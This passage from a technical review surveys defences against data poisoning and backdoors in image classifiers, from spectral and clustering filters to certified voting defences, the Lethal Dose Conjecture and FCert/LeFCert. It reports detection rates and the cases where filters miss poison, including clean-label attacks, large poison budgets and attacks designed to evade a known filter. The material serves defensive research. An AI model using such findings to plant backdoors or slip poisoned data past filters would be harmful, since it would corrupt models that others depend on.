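The method assumes that poison makes up less than half of the class. Tamang (2026) retested it up to that limit in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, measuring the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, where 50% is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, this chance fell from 93% with 1% of the whole training set poisoned to 81% with 5% and 55% with 10%. At 10%, the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

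With a 10% budget, 5,000 poisoned images share a label with 5,000 clean ones. The class average then lies midway between the two groups, so both get similar scores. *Activation clustering*, which splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller, also found nothing at that level. Tamang's version flags a group only if it makes up at most 35% of the class, and here the poisoned images make up half. In a data set with 100 equal classes, a 1% budget is enough to double the size of one class, though an engineer might notice the change.

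The filter did better on chest X-rays, with figures of 99%, 94% and 89% at the same three budgets.

Clean-label backdoors are a more serious problem, because they don't need many poisoned images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral filter on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The poisoned class was identified in advance, and the filter could flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images, and in its best case it found almost half. The features of the poisoned images overlapped with those of the clean ones, so the poisoned images didn't form a separate group.

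### Comparing each image with trusted ones

Ordinary variation can also hide poison. Birds in flight and birds on branches may differ more from each other than poisoned birds do from clean ones. To remove this variation, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, use about 30 trusted images per class. For each training image, they find the weighted average of its class's trusted feature vectors that comes closest to its own, then keep the difference:

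$$r_i=f(x_i)-\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j^{\text{trusted}}),\qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\alpha_{ij}=1 .$$

For a photo of a bird in flight, the method can mostly use trusted photos of birds in flight, so little of the pose remains in r_i. A clean image can also have a large remainder, because 30 trusted photos can't cover every kind of bird. The method therefore looks for a class in which many remainders point the same way, and flags the images whose remainders extend unusually far in that direction. The threshold is set using the trusted images, so poisoned images can't shift it directly.

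Yang and colleagues tested the method against twelve backdoor attacks, four of them clean-label, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On average, it found more than 99.5% of poisoned images on each data set and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean ones. After retraining, the average attack success rate was below 1%, and accuracy was within 0.3 points of what perfect filtering would give.

These results are much better than the older filters achieved on difficult backdoors. But the tests mostly covered attacks that worked more than 80% of the time, which probably left a clear signal in the features. Three of the clean-label attacks were too weak to include on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The method also assumes the attacker has a single target class.

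### Detectors built on ImageBind

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise poison from the features of a large pretrained network. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* uses ImageBind, a network with 1.2 billion parameters that gives images, text and sound comparable features. It trains four simple classifiers as detectors, using the features of 500 ordinary ImageNet photos and 500 altered by projected gradient descent.

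The SVM detector classified every held-out image correctly, even when trained on 10% of the 1,000 images. When trained on half of the images, a random forest scored 99.4%, naive Bayes 99.0% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 100%. Further tests on 26,000 ImageNet images and two collections of faces, TrueFace and 140K Real and Fake Faces, brought the total to 176,200 images. The SVM again did best. All the detectors were weaker on images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools a network.

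These experiments did not test real poisoning. The "poisoned" images had been altered to fool a network that was already trained, and nobody trained a model on them to see whether they did any harm or whether removing them helped. The scores show that a detector using ImageBind's features can find this kind of pixel change, including in faces when it was trained only on ImageNet photos. Such a detector might also help find some unlearnable images, whose noise comes from similar methods. The scores give little evidence about whether it would find a mislabelled photo with no altered pixels, or a backdoor trigger that was not in its training data.

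### Clean images lost to the filter

Poisoned images are rare, so even an accurate filter can discard more clean images than poisoned ones. Suppose 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, and a filter catches 99.5% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the clean images. It discards about 498 poisoned images and 990 clean ones. Filters can also raise false alarms when no images are poisoned. In two of Tamang's five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, activation clustering flagged at least 3% of the images.

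The clean images that a filter discards are often unusual ones, such as a rare breed or an odd camera angle. Average accuracy may barely change, as in Tran and colleagues' tests, but the model could get worse at recognising those cases, so engineers should check accuracy on small groups as well as on the whole test set.

Most of these detection rates also come from attacks that were not designed to evade the filter. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed that an attacker who knows the filter can make poisoned examples that pass it and still do serious damage.

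## How much poisoning can be provably tolerated, and do better features raise the limit?

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. A *certified* defence comes with a proof that, for a given test image, up to a certain number of poisoned examples cannot change the prediction, whatever those examples look like. Researchers report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and whose proof covers a given number of poisoned examples.

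### Splitting the data and taking a vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) limit how many models any one training example can affect. They split the training set into k parts by a fixed rule, train a separate network on each part and let the k networks vote on each test image. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder as the part number. Each image's part depends only on that image, so an attacker can't move clean images between parts by inserting others. Training also has to be repeatable, so they sort the images in each part and fix the random seed.

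Inserting or deleting one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading class to a rival, which cuts the lead by two. If the leader has n₁ votes and a rival has n₂, the rival cannot win as long as the number of insertions and deletions is at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2} \right\rfloor ,$$

where t is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 if the leader does. The guarantee is the smallest of these values over all rivals.

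Suppose 50 networks vote 35 to 15. After nine changes the vote is at worst 26 to 24, and after ten it is at worst 25 to 25. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to stay the same for up to ten changes if ties go to the original winner, and up to nine if they don't. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so a guarantee of nine changes covers only four altered images.

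Even a unanimous vote can't guarantee a prediction against more than k/2 changes, which is a reason to use many parts. But each network then trains on fewer images. The last column of the table gives the number of changes that the predictions for at least half of the test images provably withstand.

| Data set | Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
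| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Nine changes are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Even without an attack, the vote is much less accurate than a ResNet-18 trained on all the images, which reaches about 95%.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces *finite aggregation*, which gives a larger guarantee with the same amount of data per network. The method splits the data into kd parts and trains kd networks, each on d of the parts. Each network still sees 1/k of the data on average, but each example reaches d networks instead of one. There are also d times as many votes, and the defender knows which networks train on each part.

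With k = 50 and d = 16, there are 800 networks, and one poisoned example reaches 16 of them. If all 16 vote for the leader, the example can cut the lead by at most 32 votes out of 800, the same 4% as with 50 separate parts. If instead 10 vote for the leader, 4 already vote for the rival and 2 vote for other classes, the lead can fall by at most 22 votes. The proof assumes that the attacker picks the most damaging parts, and its guarantee is never weaker than the one for separate parts with the same overall vote shares.

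The gains are modest. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy at 10 changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3% with almost no change in clean accuracy, but this required training 1,600 networks instead of 50. The largest gains were 3.1 points on MNIST and 4.8 on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

There may be a limit that no defence can beat. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that it depends on how many clean examples the task requires. Let N be the size of the training set. Let n be the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learning method needs to classify a given test image correctly with some fixed probability. The conjecture is that any defence can tolerate at most

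$$\Theta\!\left(\frac{N}{n}\right)$$

poisoned examples, where Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". Beyond that, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data, and can both insert and remove examples, can reduce any method to guessing.

Suppose a model needs n examples to learn to classify a test image correctly. If the attacker controls a share 1/n of the data, a random sample of n examples will contain one poisoned example on average, so a sample large enough to learn from is unlikely to be clean. The value of n differs between test images, because a handwritten 1 usually takes fewer examples to learn than an 8.

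The conjecture has been proved for three simplified tasks. One assumes a perfect extractor that puts each class in its own cluster, so the method only has to learn which label belongs to which cluster. With 100 equally common classes, this takes on the order of 100 examples, and an attacker can prevent it by poisoning on the order of 1% of the data. The amount of poisoning that can be tolerated is therefore limited even with perfect features. Another task gives every possible image an unrelated label, so that learning is pure memorisation. With a million possible images, this takes on the order of a million examples, and an attacker can prevent it by poisoning only about a millionth of the data.

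The remaining proof covers classes that follow bell curves of equal width in every direction. A test image that is almost as close to another class's centre as to its own needs more clean examples, and the share of poison it can tolerate shrinks at the same rate. Greater separation between classes therefore helps, as it did for linear classifiers under indiscriminate attack.

If the conjecture is true, deep partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Suppose each part holds n examples, so that k = N/n. If a network trained on n examples chooses the correct label with probability p₁ and the likeliest wrong label with probability p₂, the guarantee is about

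$$\frac{N\,(p_1-p_2)}{2n}.$$

With 50,000 images split into 50 parts, n is 1,000. Votes of 35 to 15 correspond to probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which again gives a guarantee of 10. If a classifier with better features reaches the same probabilities after training on only 250 images, the engineer can use 200 parts, and the guarantee rises to 40. Better features raise the limit because they reduce the number of examples needed to learn the task.

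The conjecture is hard to apply to a real data set because nobody knows the constant factor, and n is usually unknown. Suya and colleagues suggest that class separation may partly determine n. They also point out that n doesn't depend on the constraint set, although a wider set let the attack do more damage on MNIST 1–7.

### Larger guarantees from better learners

Wang, Levine and Feizi tested the idea by using *AutoAugment*, a set of ready-made recipes for distorting training images, to help each network learn more from its part of the data. On CIFAR-10, the new networks were about as accurate as the old ones trained on twice as many images. On GTSRB, they matched the old ones trained on three to four times as many.

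They then increased the number of parts until each network's accuracy fell back to its old level. At similar certified accuracy, the number of poisoned examples the vote could tolerate roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB. An augmentation recipe designed for ImageNet worked on CIFAR-10 about as well as the one designed for CIFAR-10. They also lowered the learning rate, used smaller batches and trained for at least three times as many epochs, so the gains may not come entirely from augmentation.

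Fixed features can have a similar effect. A certified defence based on nearest neighbours had seemed more robust than deep partition aggregation when low clean accuracy was acceptable. It compared images by *histograms of oriented gradients*, a hand-designed description of the edges in a picture. Wang, Levine and Feizi gave the voting classifiers in deep partition aggregation the same features and a nearest-neighbour rule, and the method then offered similar guarantees. The earlier advantage had apparently come from the features and the way of comparing them, not from a better defence.

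The most direct evidence about learned features comes from a version of deep partition aggregation that protects only against changed labels. Levine and Feizi trained one feature extractor on all the CIFAR-10 images by contrastive learning, without labels, then trained a separate linear head on the labels in each part of the dataset.

| Parts | One network from scratch | One head on shared features | Vote of the heads | Label changes tolerated by half the test images |
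|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 35.2% | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

With 1,000 parts, each head had only about 50 labelled images but was more than three times as accurate as a network trained from scratch on a part of that size. With 50 and 250 parts, the guarantee for the median image was at or just below the ceiling of k/2, so the heads were accurate enough to justify using more parts. On MNIST 1–7, a specialised version protected every correctly classified test image (95.5% of the total) against 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007.

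The 392 label changes are not directly comparable with the 9 insertions or deletions that networks trained from scratch could tolerate. An attacker who can change only labels is weaker, and the proof depends on this restriction because the shared extractor learned from the training images. If the extractor had learned from other, clean images, the same vote would also give a guarantee against inserted images, but Levine and Feizi didn't test this.

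### Guarantees from a handful of images

In *few-shot classification*, an engineer builds a classifier from a pretrained extractor and only a few labelled images per class, called *support images*. Splitting such a small set into parts wastes much of it. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) instead uses the distances between features directly, with CLIP or DINOv2 as the frozen extractor.

For each class, FCert measures the distance from the test image's features to those of the K support images and sorts the distances from smallest to largest. It discards the m smallest and the m largest, then averages the rest:

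$$R_c=\frac{1}{K-2m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{K-m} d_i .$$

The classifier predicts the class with the smallest average. An attacker who replaces T of a class's support images, where T is at most m, can shift the averaged range by at most T places in the sorted list of clean distances.

Suppose the distances to five dog images are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and m is 1. The average is (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3. An attacker who replaces the closest dog image with a very distant one raises the average to (3 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4. If the distances to five cat images are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, replacing one cat image can lower that average from 6 to 5. Even if the attacker does both, the classifier still predicts "dog".

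The classifier discards the poisoned image's distance, so it doesn't matter how extreme the image is. An attacker therefore loses the advantage that a wide constraint set gives when a linear head trains on the poisoned data. The guarantee depends on how much closer the test image is to its own class than to other classes, and on how much those distances vary. Better features can improve both. Wang, Zou and Jia also proved that their guarantee is tight, meaning that one more poisoned image than the guarantee allows can cause a tie or a wrong prediction.

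*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced *LeFCert*, which also uses CLIP's text features. It compares the test image with the support images and with a caption such as "A photo of a frog", which the attacker can't change. The weight on the caption depends on how far the support images are from it. The method trims those distances too, which limits the effect of poisoned images on the weight.

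The main tests used five classes with ten support images each. An attacker with budget T may replace or relabel up to T of these 50 images in any way, so T = 3 means 6% of them. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at T = 3.

| Method | CIFAR-FS | tieredImageNet | CUB200-2011 (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 80%, 48% | 82%, 56% | 86%, 46% |
| Deep partition aggregation | 88%, 60% | 88%, 66% | 94%, 66% |
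| FCert | 88%, 72% | 92%, 70% | 96%, 66% |
| LeFCert | 98%, 96% | 98%, 92% | 96%, 84% |

CIFAR-FS and tieredImageNet are few-shot versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Each figure comes from 50 test images, so the difference between 98% and 96% is one image. At T = 5, certified accuracy was 0% for all four methods. An attacker who replaces five of the ten images in one class leaves that class without a clean majority.

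LeFCert's advantage probably comes mostly from the captions, since without them it is the same method as FCert. A zero-shot classifier uses only captions, so poisoned support images can't affect it. Lai and colleagues didn't include one as a baseline, so it is hard to tell how much LeFCert gains from using the support images safely.

LeFCert could provably tolerate poisoning of more than half of a class's images only when the attacker was also limited in how much each image could be changed. For very small pixel changes, a version that adds noise to the images and then removes it had a certified accuracy of 48% on tieredImageNet at T = 7. This version took about an hour to process 50 test images, compared with five seconds for ordinary LeFCert.

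These proofs assume that the extractor is untouched. The attacker may know all of its weights but can change only the support images. If CLIP learned a backdoor during pretraining, the guarantee may only mean that altering the support images can't change a wrong prediction. When each network trains from scratch on its own part of the data, the guarantee also covers the learned features. An engineer who uses a pretrained extractor can get a much larger guarantee, but has to trust the extractor.

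### Counting label changes for a linear classifier

Gupta and colleagues study how many training labels an attacker would have to change to alter one prediction of an ordinary linear classifier that uses no voting or trimming. They define this number as the fewest label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and also gives the test image the attacker's label. Finding the exact number is NP-complete, so they calculate a lower and an upper estimate.

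The lower estimate comes from splitting the data into small parts, solving each part exactly and adding up the results. The total can't exceed the true number, because any set of changes that works for the whole data set must also work within each part. The upper estimate comes from adding many copies of the test image with the attacker's label, training a linear classifier and counting the original training examples it gets wrong. Changing those examples' labels is enough for that classifier to fit all the data.

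The estimates can be far apart. For telling pullovers from shirts in FashionMNIST, with 10,800 training images, the lower estimate averaged 0.01 and the higher one 1,390. The lower estimate is probably so small because a linear classifier can usually fit a part with fewer images than pixels without any label changes. For handwritten 0s and 4s, with 1,404 training examples, the averages were 0.03 and 10.8. In one case, changing two labels was enough for a linear classifier to fit the data and label a 0 as a 4.

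An attack can fail even when the number is low, because the victim's training may not choose the classifier that Gupta and colleagues found. When they changed the labels counted in the upper estimate and retrained, the test image got the attacker's label 98% of the time on FashionMNIST but only 17% on the digits.

Better features did not raise the upper estimate in their text experiments. With equal amounts of training data, the average upper estimate was lower on all four tasks with features from BERT, a pretrained language model, than with simple word-based features. This could mean that less poison is enough to change a prediction, since BERT's longer feature vectors make it easier to fit one odd example. But the definition also counts label changes needed only to make the training data perfectly separable. Features that separate the classes better require fewer of those changes, which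 lowers the estimate even if the prediction is no easier to attack.

### The gap between proof and practice

Certified accuracy is often far below the accuracy that remains under known attacks. Suya and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10. Deep partition aggregation, with the augmented networks and 500 parts, has a certified accuracy of 0% at a budget of 0.5%, or 250 poisoned images. The best attack they knew of, Gradient Canceling, left an ordinary ResNet-18 with 81% accuracy at a budget of 3%. On MNIST, finite aggregation with k = 1,200 has a certified accuracy of 0% at a 1% budget, while Gradient Canceling left about 90% accuracy at 3%.

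The zeros arise partly because the number of parts limits the guarantee. With 500 parts, no guarantee can exceed 250 changes, and an image could be certified against 250 only if the vote were unanimous. A 3% budget is 1,500 images, so covering it would require at least 3,000 parts, each with about 17 images, or fewer than two per class. A network can't learn CIFAR-10 from scratch with so few images, but a head on strong pretrained features might learn enough for the vote to be useful.

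The proofs also treat each test image separately, as if the attacker could use every allowed change against that image alone. If an attacker can cause an error on either of two test images but not both, certified accuracy on the pair is 0%, although actual accuracy can't fall below 50%. For a single change on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, Wang, Levine and Feizi found a certified accuracy of 67.9% and a proved minimum of 68.8% over the whole test set. The difference can be larger when the attacker is allowed more changes. When Lai and colleagues required the attacker to use the same four poisoned images against all test images, the guaranteed accuracy on tieredImageNet rose from 71% to 85%.

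Voting proofs also assume that one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of the network trained on the part containing it. With 500 parts, one bad image among 100 would then decide the network's vote on any test image. Suya and colleagues argue that a part with well-separated classes may often resist a single inserted image. The proofs also allow for an attacker who deletes or alters clean images, which can do more damage than inserting new ones.

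The true worst case lies between the certified and observed figures. Suya and colleagues doubt that any attack with a 0.5% poisoning budget could cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, but stronger attacks may appear. The two figures also come from different classifiers, since the 81% is for one network trained on all the data and the 0% is for a vote.

The gap between how much poisoning a defense provably tolerates and how much an attack needs appears smaller for targeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, deep partition aggregation provably protects half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions, while gradient matching succeeded 70% of the time against easy targets with 50 poisoned images. Gradient matching was tested on an undefended network, but 9 and 50 are much closer than the corresponding figures for indiscriminate attacks.
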